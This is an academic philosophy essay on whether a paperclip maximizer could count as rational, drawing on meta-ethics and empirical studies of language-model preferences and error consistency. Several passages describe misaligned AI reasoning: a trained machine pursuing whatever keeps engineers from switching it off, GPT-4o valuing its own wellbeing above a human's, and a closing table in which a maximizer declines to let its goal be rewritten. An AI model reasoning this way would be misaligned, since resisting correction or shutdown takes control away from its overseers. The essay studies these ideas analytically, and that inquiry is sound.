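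Intended ends aren't always bad, either. Parents praise children for being kind and hope they will eventually be kind without praise. Armstrong imagines rewarding a saintly AI for ever more saintly behaviour. If it's irrational to act on an end that someone else deliberately instilled, then the saintly AI is irrational, and so is an adult who is kind because his mother brought him up to be. Armstrong lists both reinforcement learning and evolution as ways an agent could come to have a given goal. He is concerned only with whether such an agent could exist, but the comparison is useful because both processes give an agent ends that it had no part in selecting.

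Imposition seems to matter more when the new end replaces an old one. Suppose surgeons replace a charity worker's concern for saving lives with a concern for paperclips. Before the operation she would have been horrified, and she could reasonably have asked her friends to have the change reversed. We might say that her earlier values still have some authority over her, or that the person who wakes up is pursuing somebody else's project. The fourth machine had no ends before training, so training did not override any. A system that had already formed other ends earlier in training would be more like the charity worker.

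If being unable to give up a goal undermines the machine's rationality, it ought to undermine that of Rawls's grass-counter too. A machine that could not revise its goal, however much it learned, may seem more like a victim of compulsion than an agent with a strange project. But Rawls stipulated that there was no feasible way to change the grass-counter, and he still accepted the man as rational.

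How an agent acquired an end can therefore support a complaint against whoever instilled it, and perhaps a claim on behalf of the agent's earlier self. But for the machine described here, it isn't a reason to reject step 2.

### The argument applied to each concession

Step 2 is easier to defend for some meanings of "rational" than for others, so what the argument commits a philosopher to depends on what they conceded about the man.

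If we concede only that the human eccentric is coherent, then a maximizer whose attitudes fit together is structurally rational too. An objectivist gives up almost nothing by accepting this conclusion, since she can still say that the machine's end is worthless.

Suppose the concession is instead that the man has *most reason* to count grass. Street bases this on her principle that an agent's reasons come from its own values. Nothing in that principle restricts it to humans, so she has to accept that a coherent and informed maximizer would have most reason to make paperclips. She already accepts that a coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people, so this conclusion is of the same kind, though the outcome would be more disastrous. Williams is committed to a little less, because his account only limits the reasons an agent can have. On his account, the machine could not reach a reason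 to spare human lives by deliberating soundly from its single end, unless living humans happened to be useful to it. It would therefore have no reason to spare them for their own sake, and little to weigh against making paperclips. Sobel's appeal to future desires doesn't change this as long as the machine will go on wanting the same thing.

The argument is weakest against someone who conceded that counting is *good for* the man. Rawls defined the good of a person, and the maximizer may not be the sort of thing for which anything can be good or bad. Oil is good for an engine only in the sense that it keeps the engine running, not in the way that having friends is good for a child. If the machine feels nothing, one can say the same of it. Philosophers who think that getting what you want is good for you even if you never feel any satisfaction would have to accept that each new paperclip benefits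 the machine. Others can accept that counting grass is good for the man but deny that making paperclips is good for the machine. The machine's lack of enjoyment is a serious reason to deny this, though it did little to show that the machine was irrational.

The last concession is that nobody can correctly say the man on the lawn ought to do anything else. Hume and Rawls never made it, because each had a separate account of moral criticism, so they have no such concession to extend to the maximizer. Street did make it, if "ought" means "has most reason to". Extended to the maximizer, it means that nobody can correctly say the machine ought to stop when it begins taking hospitals apart for steel, which is harder to accept than the mild claim about the man.

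### What three theories tell the maximizer to do

In *Alienation and meta-ethics*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether what a person should do could hold no appeal for her, even after she fully understood everything relevant. By "should" he means all things considered, not only morally. He compares three views on this question.

Externalist realism holds that there are facts about what we should do that don't depend on our values, and that someone could understand these facts completely without caring. Carlsmith's example is a universe in which everyone ought above all to maximize the amount of helium. Humans might see an airtight proof of this and still feel no urge to make any. Internalist realism also holds that the facts are independent of us, but adds that anyone who fully understood them would be moved by them. If helium really were the highest good, patient aliens could bring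 us to see what was so good about it. On the third view, internalist anti-realism, what an agent should do depends on what it already cares about, usually corrected by ideal understanding. This is close to subjectivism. Carlsmith then sets out what each view implies about a paperclip maximizer:

| View | Does what you should do depend on your current values? | Would ideal understanding bring your values into line with it? | What should the maximizer do? | What would it want after ideal reflection? |
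|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externalist realism | No | No | Promote flourishing, or whatever else is truly right | To maximize paperclips |
| Internalist realism | No | Yes | Promote flourishing, or whatever else is truly right | To promote flourishing, or whatever else is truly right |
| Internalist anti-realism | Yes | Yes | Maximize paperclips | To maximize paperclips |

Of the three views, only anti-realism leads to the conclusion that the machine should make paperclips. The two realist views reject different steps of the transfer argument. Externalist realists can agree that a coherent, informed maximizer is possible, but they reject step 2 because they deny that coherence and information are enough to make it right about what to do. Internalist realists have to reject step 3 and say that a maximizer with ideal understanding would no longer be a maximizer. Carlsmith is drawn to internalist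 realism, but he thinks it conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he considers probably correct. He also finds it hard to explain how merely learning a fact could reorganize everything an agent cares about.

A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that the table leaves out a fourth combination. What an agent should do might depend on its current values but not appeal to it even after ideal reflection. The commenter compared this to mathematics, where a mathematician chooses which objects to study but not what is true of them. On this view, a maximizer's current end would determine what it should do, but that action might not appeal to the machine. This would not support the hope that the machine should do something kinder.

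### Can "should" depend on who is speaking?

Anti-realists have tried to soften the conclusion. Carlsmith describes theories of normative language on which "the paperclipper shouldn't kill Bob" is true when we say it, while "I should kill Bob" is true when the paperclipper says it. "Should" would work rather like "here", which refers to a different place depending on who is speaking, so we would never have to say that the machine should kill Bob.

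The comparison with "here" also shows what is wrong with this reply. Someone in Cairo who says "it's dry here" doesn't disagree with someone in Glasgow who says "it's raining here". Similarly, the machine could grant that, by human standards, it shouldn't kill Bob, and then kill him without having any reason to think it had lost an argument. The two sides would still be in conflict, because Bob can't be both alive and turned into paperclips, but they wouldn't have contradicted each other.

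Lewis's theory has the same feature when each speaker's "we" includes only those who share that speaker's dispositions. Humans can then truthfully say that paperclips have no value, and the machine can truthfully reply that they do.

### Gibbard's expressivism

The conflict looks more like a real disagreement on the view of the American philosopher Allan Gibbard. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he argues that to call an action rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. On this view, someone who says that the machine shouldn't kill Bob is opposing the killing, not describing her own norms as she would be on the speaker-relative theory. A machine that says it should kill Bob is endorsing the killing. They disagree in roughly the way two people do when one says "let's go" and the other says "let's stay".

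An expressivist doesn't have to accept step 2. She may accept norms that permit a man to spend his life counting grass but forbid any agent, whatever it wants, to kill people for their metal. She can apply the second norm even to an imagined case in which she herself is a paperclip maximizer. She can then say, without contradicting herself, that the grass-counter is rational and the murderous machine isn't. But she could just as consistently accept a norm that requires every agent to pursue its own coherent ends, and she would then call both rational. Expressivism explains what she is doing when she calls an agent rational, but it doesn't determine which agents she should call rational.

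It also doesn't free her from having to give reasons. If she permits the man's project but condemns a machine's project of making a few paperclips from scrap, people can fairly ask what difference she sees between the two. She may answer that she just accepts different norms for humans and machines, but that's unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already share those norms.

Peter Railton thinks that Gibbard may be unable to separate the factual part of our talk from the normative part in the way his view requires, term by term and as a matter of fact. Railton (1992), in *Nonfactualism about normative discourse*, notes that many concepts, including "good", "reason for action" and perhaps even "meaning", have both explanatory and normative uses. This matters for the maximizer because an expressivist will want to say that the machine has all its facts right and that we reject only its norms.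 If Railton is right, it may be hard to separate the two exactly.

### Resisting the machine without calling it mistaken

A subjectivist can also accept that the machine should make paperclips and still try to stop it. Humans have their own reasons to protect Bob, and those reasons don't depend on whether the machine has made a mistake. Carlsmith allows that an anti-realist can endorse restraining, punishing or deterring the machine, or even deceiving it about meta-ethics.

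Michael Smith, writing for the same 1989 symposium as Lewis, thought this sort of position gave up too much. In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Smith (1989) distinguishes dislike from disapproval. A citizen of Leningrad may love her city and dislike Berliners, but it would be absurd for her to think that a Berliner makes a mistake by preferring Berlin. Smith himself dislikes people who grin constantly, and he would happily get rid of this dislike if someone gave him a method and a motive. To disapprove of someone, he argues, is to think that something is wrong with him, that he has been insensitive to reasons. If reason doesn't require anyone to care about justice, our disapproval of people who don't care about it becomes mere dislike, and we may start to wonder whether we should get rid of that too.

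Smith's argument about selfish people applies just as well to the maximizer. If the maximizer has overlooked no reason, our opposition to it begins to look like mere dislike, such as being annoyed by someone's grinning.

One might reply that some attitudes matter to us in a way that a distaste for grinning doesn't. A father who loves his daughter would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to her, because he can see what would happen to her if he took it. Smith anticipates this kind of reply and says that it leaves the attitude as arbitrary as before, because a person who cared only for himself could be equally glad that he had no concern for justice. The maximizer would refuse a pill that made it care about people for the same sort of reason. Smith seems right, but his point shows only that the father and the machine are both attached to what they care about. It doesn't give the father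 a reason to take the pill, or to regard his love as something he could do without.

Smith also quotes Simon Blackburn, who calls the proof that nasty people are above all unreasonable the "holy grail of moral philosophy". Blackburn thinks we can call people selfish, thoughtless or malignant without adding that they reason badly. Smith answers that calling someone malignant already accuses him of being insensitive to good reasons, and that otherwise the word would be no more of a criticism than "he is from Berlin". That goes too far, because "malignant" can tell us that someone wants others to suffer, which is good reason to keep him away from them whatever we think of his reasoning. The word also doesn't quite suit the maximizer, which bears Bob no ill will and wants only to use his atoms for something else.

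So a subjectivist can resist the machine wholeheartedly. What she can't do is tell it that it has overlooked a reason to stop.

### What Carlsmith thinks is missing

Carlsmith calls the machine Clippy. He says that even after considering such replies, he feels he has lost "a certain kind of realist hope", the hope of showing that Clippy is mistaken about its basic reasons for action. We can fight Clippy or trade with it, but it won't be true "in the eyes of the universe" that Clippy cares about the wrong things and we care about the right ones. He doesn't discuss Gibbard, but an expressivist seems open to the same complaint. She can sincerely say "Clippy is mistaken", but on her own account she is expressing norms that Clippy doesn't share, and she can't point to a further fact that settles which norms are correct.

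The loss of a hope doesn't show that subjectivism is false. A subjectivist can also say that she already gave up this hope when she accepted that a coherent Caligula could have most reason to torture people. The loss was easier to miss in his case because people share so much psychology that we can usually expect a cruel man to have some affection or shame we could appeal to, even if the philosopher has stipulated that this one doesn't. The maximizer is designed without such feelings.

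Some realist views do no better. On the externalist view, Clippy is mistaken, but it could understand its mistake perfectly and go on making paperclips. The same view allows that we could care about the wrong things, since nothing rules out that helium is what actually matters. Internalist realism comes closest to what Carlsmith hoped for, because a Clippy that fully understood its situation would see its error and stop. But that requires understanding alone to change the machine's goals, and Carlsmith thinks we lack even a rudimentary picture of how it could.

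## Does a trained machine have an end at all?

A stamping press can make thousands of paperclips an hour, but nobody calls it rational or irrational, because it has no beliefs to correct and no desires that could conflict. The third step of the transfer argument is that a paperclip maximizer could be coherent and fully informed, and only something with attitudes can be either. One of those attitudes also has to be a final end. Armstrong's argument makes it plausible that a machine could be extremely good at producing paperclips. But if the machine were only an elaborate press, accepting the grass-counter as rational would not commit anyone to a verdict on the machine.

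Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have an end. Some hold that we can ascribe desires to an agent only if we can interpret it as largely reasonable. Others think the agent must see something good in what it pursues. Street requires the agent to value what it pursues, which takes more than desiring it. The grass-counter can meet all these conditions, largely because he has many other attitudes. An agent with one end and nothing else has more trouble meeting them.

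### Making the agent out to be reasonable

We infer people's desires from their behaviour, but many combinations of belief and desire fit the same behaviour. A woman who carries an umbrella may want to stay dry and expect rain, or she may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract water. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "Mental Events" (1970) that we choose between such interpretations by looking for one that makes the person consistent, a believer of truths and a lover of the good, all by our own standards. He thought that a creature we could not interpret as largely rational would have no beliefs or desires.

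Lewis held a similar view. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he contrasts a basic desire for a long life with a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. A man born on a Tuesday would look both ways before crossing the road whichever desire he had. Lewis says we should presume he has the ordinary one, and that this presumption helps fix the content of his desires.

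The grass-counter easily qualifies as having an end. He buys bread when he is hungry, charges for his mathematical work and stays out of the mower's way. Anyone who makes sense of this behavior will also conclude that he wants to count grass, because nothing else explains how he spends his afternoons.

The maximizer has no such background, but its beliefs are accurate and its plans fit together. It falls short only in loving nothing that we recognize as good. For Davidson that counts against it, but he wanted the best overall fit, so its accuracy and consistency may make up for the lack. Lewis's example is about contrived desires, whereas wanting as many paperclips as possible is a fairly simple desire.

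It is harder to say exactly what the machine wants. If it fills warehouses with paperclips, it may want paperclips, bent steel wire, or a rising number in its inventory. If a park keeper lays plastic turf and the grass-counter goes home disappointed, we learn that he cared about real grass. We can recognize his disappointment because we know how disappointed people behave. To learn what the machine wants, we would have to offer it plastic paperclips, or a chance to edit the inventory, and see what it did.

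Some philosophers reject the demand for reasonableness altogether. *Delusions and Madmen*, by Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, starts from Capgras delusion, in which a patient insists that an impostor has replaced a husband or wife. Some patients show no concern for the missing spouse and live contentedly with the supposed impostor. The paper says that these patients still believe what they say, because they feel convinced of it. It says the same of an imagined Martian, the only one of its kind, whose feelings of conviction are just like ours but play no sensible part in its reasoning, speech or action. Lewis can't agree that the Martian has beliefs. He allowed that a madman might have beliefs and desires that play none of their usual roles in him, but only because the same physical states play those roles in others of his kind, and there are no others of the Martian's kind.

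This argument gives little support to the claim that the maximizer has beliefs and desires. Smithies and colleagues credit the Martian with beliefs because of what it feels, whereas the maximizer may have internal states that play the roles of beliefs and desires without feeling anything. Lewis defined attitudes by their roles, so his view gives better grounds for saying that the machine wants something. On his view, the machine could be one of a kind, as long as its own states played the right roles.

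### Seeing something good in it

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe suggests an experiment for anyone who thinks that people can want anything. You tell someone that you want a saucer of mud. When he asks what for, you reply that you don't want it for anything, you just want it. He will probably try to find out what makes the mud seem desirable to you. Perhaps it is a symbol of something, or you find it delightful, or you want something to call your own. Anscombe thinks that if you reject every suggestion, he will no longer understand what you mean by "want".

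The philosopher Warren Quinn described a related case in "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993). He imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he isn't trying to escape the silence. Quinn argues that this state gives him no reason to turn on radios, however reliably it moves him. He was criticizing the subjectivist idea that a bare disposition to pursue something could give a person a reason. The case also raises a doubt about whether someone in this state has an end, since the urge resembles a tic.

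Rawls's grass-counter can answer Anscombe's question by saying that counting absorbs him and that he loves arriving at an exact figure. He can compare this pleasure to that of a good meal. A listener who would hate to spend a day counting grass can still understand him. If he took no pleasure in counting and had only a settled urge to do it, he would be much closer to Quinn's man.

An agent whose only final end is paperclips can sincerely say nothing in their favour except that they are paperclips. The machine might produce fluent praise of the paperclip's elegant curve, but if it cared about the curve for its own sake, it would make other curved things too and would no longer be a paperclip maximizer.

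People's explanations also have to stop somewhere. A woman who takes an aspirin wants her headache to go away, and if we ask her why, she can say only that it hurts. We accept that answer because we have had headaches. Anscombe's defenders can point out that "it hurts" describes something bad about a headache, while "it's a paperclip" only names the object again. The difference is real, but a dog can want to get through a door without having any view of what is good about the other side. Anscombe's question seems better suited to criticizing an end than to showing that an agent has none.

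### Valuing and merely desiring

Street's version of subjectivism covers the maximizer only if it values paperclips. *Aligning with the Good* (Mitchell-Yellin 2015) explains why desire alone is not enough for Street. On her view, a consideration is a reason for an agent if the judgment that it is one would survive scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's own evaluative judgments. In Mitchell-Yellin's example, if someone wants to dance but judges dancing worthless, his judgment that the desire gives him a reason to go to a dance party may not survive, even though he still wants to go. Street also thinks that someone who sees no reason to take the means she knows are necessary to an end does not really value that end, though she may still desire it.

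Mitchell-Yellin borrows a fuller account of valuing from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. On this account, a person who values something tends to judge it valuable, respond to it emotionally, think he has reason to respond that way, and be motivated to act accordingly. Mitchell-Yellin judges a life of meditation on a mountaintop worthwhile, but he isn't drawn to it or sad to miss it, so he doesn't value it in this sense.

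The grass-counter probably values counting. A new lawn excites him, a week of rain gets him down, and he thinks both feelings are appropriate. But he might instead regard counting as a silly pastime he happens to enjoy, in which case he would lack the first tendency. Anyone using him to illustrate Street's view has to add that he thinks counting is worthwhile.

The maximizer has the motivation and consistently takes the necessary means. But its description doesn't include emotions or a judgment that paperclips are valuable. A machine that only predicted which actions would produce paperclips, and then performed them, would fit the description. On Scheffler's account, then, the machine as described doesn't value paperclips, and Street would have no grounds for saying that it has most reason to make them.

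Other accounts of valuing are easier to meet. *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* lists philosophers who treat valuing as a kind of desire, as a judgment that something is good, or as a combination of judgment and motivation. For Lewis, the machine would have to desire to desire paperclips. It would certainly want to keep wanting them, because, as Bostrom points out, an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. But it would want this only as a means. If it wanted this for its own sake, it would have a second final end and no longer fit the definition.

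The philosopher Michael Bratman doubts that an agent's standpoint consists of evaluative judgments, as Street holds. A mother's love for her children shapes how she deliberates, yet she doesn't think strangers are mistaken if they don't love her children as she does. Bratman suggests that a standpoint can instead consist of commitments of the will, such as settled policies about how to deliberate. A machine could have a policy of letting the number of paperclips settle every choice, so his proposal would make it much easier for the machine to have a standpoint.

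Mitchell-Yellin defends Street by arguing that value judgments don't require so much agreement either. He values the life of a philosopher without thinking that someone like him who chose to live on a mountaintop would be mistaken. He also notes Michael Ridge's claim that Street's view reduces to something like Williams's, on which a person's reasons depend on his desires. If Ridge is right, it may be enough that paperclips motivate the machine.

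### Is successful planning enough?

Many people will find all this too fussy. If the machine's steel supplier goes bankrupt, it buys scrap. If a strike closes the railway, it charters lorries. If a town council refuses planning permission, it finds out which councillors are up for re-election. A jammed press stops, but this machine finds another way to get the same result, even in situations its engineers never considered. We can predict its behaviour by asking what would produce the most paperclips, and we may have no other practical way. Daniel Dennett argued similarly in "Intentional Systems" (1971) that the easiest way to predict what a good chess computer will do is to treat it as wanting to win. He later held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way.

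This reply seems right about ends in the thin sense that instrumental rationality requires. It also explains why we shouldn't take every such description seriously. In Bostrom's example, someone complains that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about her hot chocolate. We can explain the delay by a pump and a heater, and ascribing thoughts to the machine doesn't help us predict anything further.

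But Bostrom complicates the reply by saying that motivations may need to be functionally integrated with an agent's decision processes for the agent to "have" them. He also considers a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and he offers "optimization process" as a more neutral name for it. The orthogonality thesis could still hold for such a system if engineers could build it to pursue any given goal.

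Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the machine having desires, because he wants to know what powerful systems would do, and an optimization process without desires could use up the world's steel just as quickly. The transfer argument is less robust. A system without beliefs, desires or intentions can't be structurally rational or irrational, so we couldn't call it a coherent eccentric even though we would have to fear it.

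So the argument works only if the machine is a planner with something recognizably like beliefs and intentions. If it is, and its attitudes fit together, anyone who accepts that the grass-counter is coherent must accept that the machine is too. Street's claim that an agent has most reason to pursue what it values is harder to extend to the machine, which might plan very well without valuing anything.

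### What training rewards and what the machine pursues

So far we have stipulated that the machine has a single end, assuming that training could supply one. But the score that guides training is part of the procedure, and nothing guarantees that the system will come to want a high score, or whatever the engineers meant the score to measure. Similarly, the grass-counter was raised with sweets and praise as rewards for counting, but came to want to count with or without the sweets.

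Suppose engineers put a camera at the end of a conveyor belt and reward the machine for each paperclip the camera registers. After training, the machine might pursue paperclips, high camera counts, shiny objects on belts, or whatever keeps the engineers from switching it off. Or it might have no end, only a large set of habits that work well in that factory. All these machines could earn the same reward during training. Their behavior would differ only later, perhaps when someone showed the camera a photograph of a paperclip.

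Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a distinction that helps here. They call a system's consistent error its bias, and divide it in two:

bias = bias(mesa) + bias(spec)

The "mesa" part is the average gap between what the system does and what the training objective rewards, as when a machine goes after shiny objects although it was rewarded for camera counts. The "spec" part is the gap between that objective and the one its developers intended, as when engineers reward camera counts but want usable paperclips. Hägele and colleagues worry that as systems become more capable, the first gap will close and the second will come to dominate. A very capable machine might then produce exactly what its training rewarded. Even so, we couldn't tell from its behaviour alone whether it wanted camera counts for their own sake or as a means to staying switched on.

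In 2012 Bostrom wrote that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as maximizing paperclips, than one with human-like values. That is plausible for goals that programmers write in by hand. But developers first train large language models, which power today's chatbots, to predict large amounts of human text, and then to give answers that people approve of. Neither stage is designed to give the model a single final end. Researchers have recently tried to measure what these models prefer.

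### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these outcomes to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and made each model choose one outcome from each pair. They asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the answers to get the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

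They then looked for a scale of value, or utility, that would account for the choices. Their method treats the utility of each outcome as varying around an average μ with a spread σ. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. If a model's choices were mostly random or contradictory, no set of values for μ and σ would predict them well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as the models got larger.

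They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to money, money to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle in a random set of three outcomes fell below 1%. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of such sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its possible results.

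Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether these preferences shape anything else. In 20 small scenarios, a starting situation led to a good or bad result with stated probabilities. Larger models tended to value the starting situations as means to the results, and this tendency disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their own highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

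Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". They have strong evidence that the models rank outcomes consistently, but a system can do that without valuing any of them. If a program always chose the outcome whose description came first in alphabetical order, its choices would never form a cycle, and a utility scale would fit them perfectly. The results on means and open-ended choices are harder to explain without attributing values to the models, though a model that names a favourite painting has not shown that it would act to protect it.

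The method can also hide some inconsistency. If a model always picked whichever option came first, pooling the two orders would make it look indifferent between the outcomes, when it was really choosing by position. One of the paper's own findings also gives some reason to doubt coherence. When the researchers offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, $1,000 now or a different sum later, it discounted the future hyperbolically, as people often do. Hyperbolic discounters can prefer the larger, later sum when both are far off and switch to the smaller one when it comes close, so that their plans conflict over time.

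None of this makes the models paperclip maximizers, because their choices ranked hundreds of unrelated things. Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. For different amounts of a good, Mazeika and colleagues often got a close fit from a formula in which value rises with the logarithm of the amount, so that going from 10 to 20 units adds as much value as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, would value every additional paperclip equally.

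### When models fail, do they fail consistently?

An agent with a single end ought to show it in its mistakes as well. If a system keeps doing something other than what its developers wanted, and always errs in the same direction, it may be pursuing an end of its own. If its errors scatter, that explanation looks less likely. Hägele and colleagues measured this by splitting error into two parts:

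error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, a model that always chooses the same wrong answer has high bias, and one that chooses a different answer every time has high variance. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when all the error is consistent, to 1, when none of it is. A model's error-incoherence can rise even as its total error falls. If its bias² falls from 4 to 1 and its variance falls from 6 to 4, its total error halves, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

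They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Because harder questions need more reasoning, the researchers also compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisier.

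Hägele and colleagues deliberately gave small models a single target by training them to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where the procedure was heading sooner than they learned to follow it consistently.

Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they are likely to fail in ways that don't correspond to the pursuit of any stable goal. RobertM's post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the paper switches between its technical measure and the ordinary meaning of "incoherence". By the technical measure, a broken model that gave the same wrong answer to everything would be perfectly coherent. One of the researchers replied under the post, agreeing that the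 word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researchers also conceded that they had overstated some of the implications for alignment, but they defended the results, particularly the link between longer tasks and more erratic errors.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions how to explain that link. A long chain of reasoning may justify more of the available answers than a short one can. If so, answers from longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. Comparing short and long attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

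The results are also hard to use as evidence of whether a system has an end, because consistent error doesn't require one and erratic error doesn't rule one out. A man who always says that Sydney is the capital of Australia may just be misinformed. A paperclip maximizer might be bad at chess and lose in a different way every time, and it might even choose at random between two equally good steel suppliers. The study would count against a single hidden end if the models kept failing to serve it, but the researchers measured errors against the correct answers to set tasks and had no such end to test for.

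The two studies are compatible, since a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make scattered mistakes in a long calculation. Neither found a model with only one end. If one of these models does have ends, it is more like the grass-counter than the maximizer in that we could interpret a strange preference, as we do his, against many others that we already understand.

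## Would reflection or the nature of agency change the machine's end?

Suppose training has made a machine a paperclip maximizer. Engineers could retrain it, or a cosmic ray could scramble its memory, but neither would show that it had been irrational to want paperclips. A subjectivist cares about change that comes from the agent's own standpoint, as when a person stops wanting something after learning more and thinking harder. If enough reflection would lead any agent to give up paperclips, a coherent and fully informed maximizer is impossible, and step 3 of the transfer argument fails. The grass-counter might still want to count grass after the same reflection, and a subjectivist could then call him rational but not the machine.

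Constitutivists look elsewhere. They think that merely being an agent commits the machine to more than paperclips, whether or not it has noticed. (It might also discover that paperclips are objectively worthless, but only an objectivist can appeal to that.)

### How reflection changes a person

A woman plans to retire to a small island because she likes quiet. Then she imagines a week there in February, with the ferry cancelled and nobody to talk to, and the plan no longer appeals to her. She also remembers that she wants to see her grandchildren every Sunday, which she can't do from the island. She thinks about what she has enjoyed most, such as mending clocks and teaching a boy chess, and decides that what she really likes is patient work. She starts looking for a workshop in town.

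Her desires have changed in response to vivid information, to a conflict between them, and to a search for what they have in common. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) revisits the account of such changes he gave thirty years earlier in *The Moral Problem*. He takes the role of imagination from Williams and treats it as a matter of coherence. If the thought of singing in a choir pleases her for its own sake, but she isn't inclined to join one when she believes she could, her feelings and motives don't fit together. Smith also thinks desires should be suitably general and form a unified set.

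Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, lists the rest of Smith's conditions. A fully rational agent has the full information and sound reasoning that Rawls also required, and isn't depressed or apathetic. None of these conditions requires the agent to arrive at a particular end. A condition that required rejecting paperclips would rule out a rational paperclip maximizer by definition.

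### Would everyone come to want the same things?

People could meet all these conditions and still want different things. Smith thought their desires would then be arbitrary, and that arbitrary desires can't give anyone reasons. So he argued that there are reasons for action only if all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires. "All" has to cover every possible agent, including the paperclip maximizer. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, since a different population might have agreed on something else.

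Smith counted people's tastes among their circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have reason to go to the wine bar. Rational agents could therefore like different drinks and still all want the same thing for themselves in the same circumstances.

Sobel points out that this works for tastes but not for ideals, a distinction he takes from Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in any situation where he likes it. He opposes cruelty unconditionally, so he wants not to be cruel even in situations where he would want to be. Full convergence would require rational agents to agree on which preferences are mere tastes and to share all their ideals.

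The grass-counter's end may be compatible with convergence. If he would happily watch birds instead once he preferred to, counting grass is a taste, and everyone could agree that people may indulge harmless tastes. The maximizer, however, wants paperclips to exist even in a future where it no longer wants them. Its end is therefore like an ideal, and convergence would require the maximizer either to give it up or to persuade everyone else to share it.

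Smith expected convergence for two reasons. He thought rational people's desires follow their beliefs about what is desirable, so good arguments would change both. He also thought moral argument had tended to produce agreement. Sobel replies that much of that agreement came from force, guile, religious authority or a moral vocabulary that the parties shared. Smith needs evidence that argument alone can unite agents who begin with radically different desires. A maximizer could easily produce unanimity by killing everyone who disagreed, but Sobel adds that agreement among actual humans wouldn't be enough, because we can't "make ourselves right by killing dissenters".

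Sobel also denies that reasons depend on convergence. If they did, one lasting disagreement among ideal agents would leave nobody with a reason to avoid pain or to choose an ice cream they like over one that disgusts them. That seems too much to accept in order to rule out eccentrics, and few subjectivists would accept it.

Smith now accepts that his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who try to bring all their beliefs and desires into balance and take each other's objections seriously. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. To show that one of them isn't an ideal reasoner, Smith would have to say which of their starting points deserve belief, and he can't do that without assuming the facts about desirability that convergence was supposed to establish. Shinger and Shcanlon at least both grew up among humans,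 and an agent that starts out wanting paperclips would have to change much more to agree with either of them.

### What reflection has to work on

The woman with the island had several desires, and each change in her plans drew on one she already had. The maximizer has only one final end, so it has no other to draw on. However vividly it imagines a city full of living people, imagining something changes what someone wants by pleasing or upsetting them, and nothing in the machine's description implies that people would please or upset it. With a single final end, it also has no conflict between final ends to resolve, and its desires are already about as unified as they can be.

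A person has reason to adopt a wider principle when it makes sense of several narrower wants, as patient work did for the clocks and the chess. The machine wants only paperclips, so it has no such reason to care about fasteners of every kind. It passes these tests more easily than the grass-counter, who has to reconcile his afternoons on the lawn with hunger, tiredness and perhaps some loneliness.

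In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) argues that no agent can learn a new final end, because learning needs feedback, which means comparing how things are with how they should be. AlphaZero, a chess program, learned to value its queen by finding that keeping the queen usually helps it win, and it will give the queen up whenever that wins the game. If a machine revises its goal of making paperclips because the goal falls short of some standard, then meeting that standard was its real final end and making paperclips was a means. If it revises the goal without any standard, the change is arbitrary and doesn't count as learning.

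### Paperclips or staples?

The maximizer might consider rewriting itself to want staples. It expects to finish the 1,000 paperclips now on its production line whatever it decides, and to make only staples afterward if it switches.

| Expected result | Stay with paperclips | Switch to staples |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Staples | 0 | 5,000,000 |

After the switch, the machine would judge by the bottom row and be glad it had changed. But it has to decide before the switch, when only the top row matters to it. Switching would lead to 1,000 paperclips and staying as it is would lead to 1,000,000, so it doesn't switch. It can decide this without being stubborn or afraid of change, because it judges rewriting itself like any other action, by how many paperclips would result.

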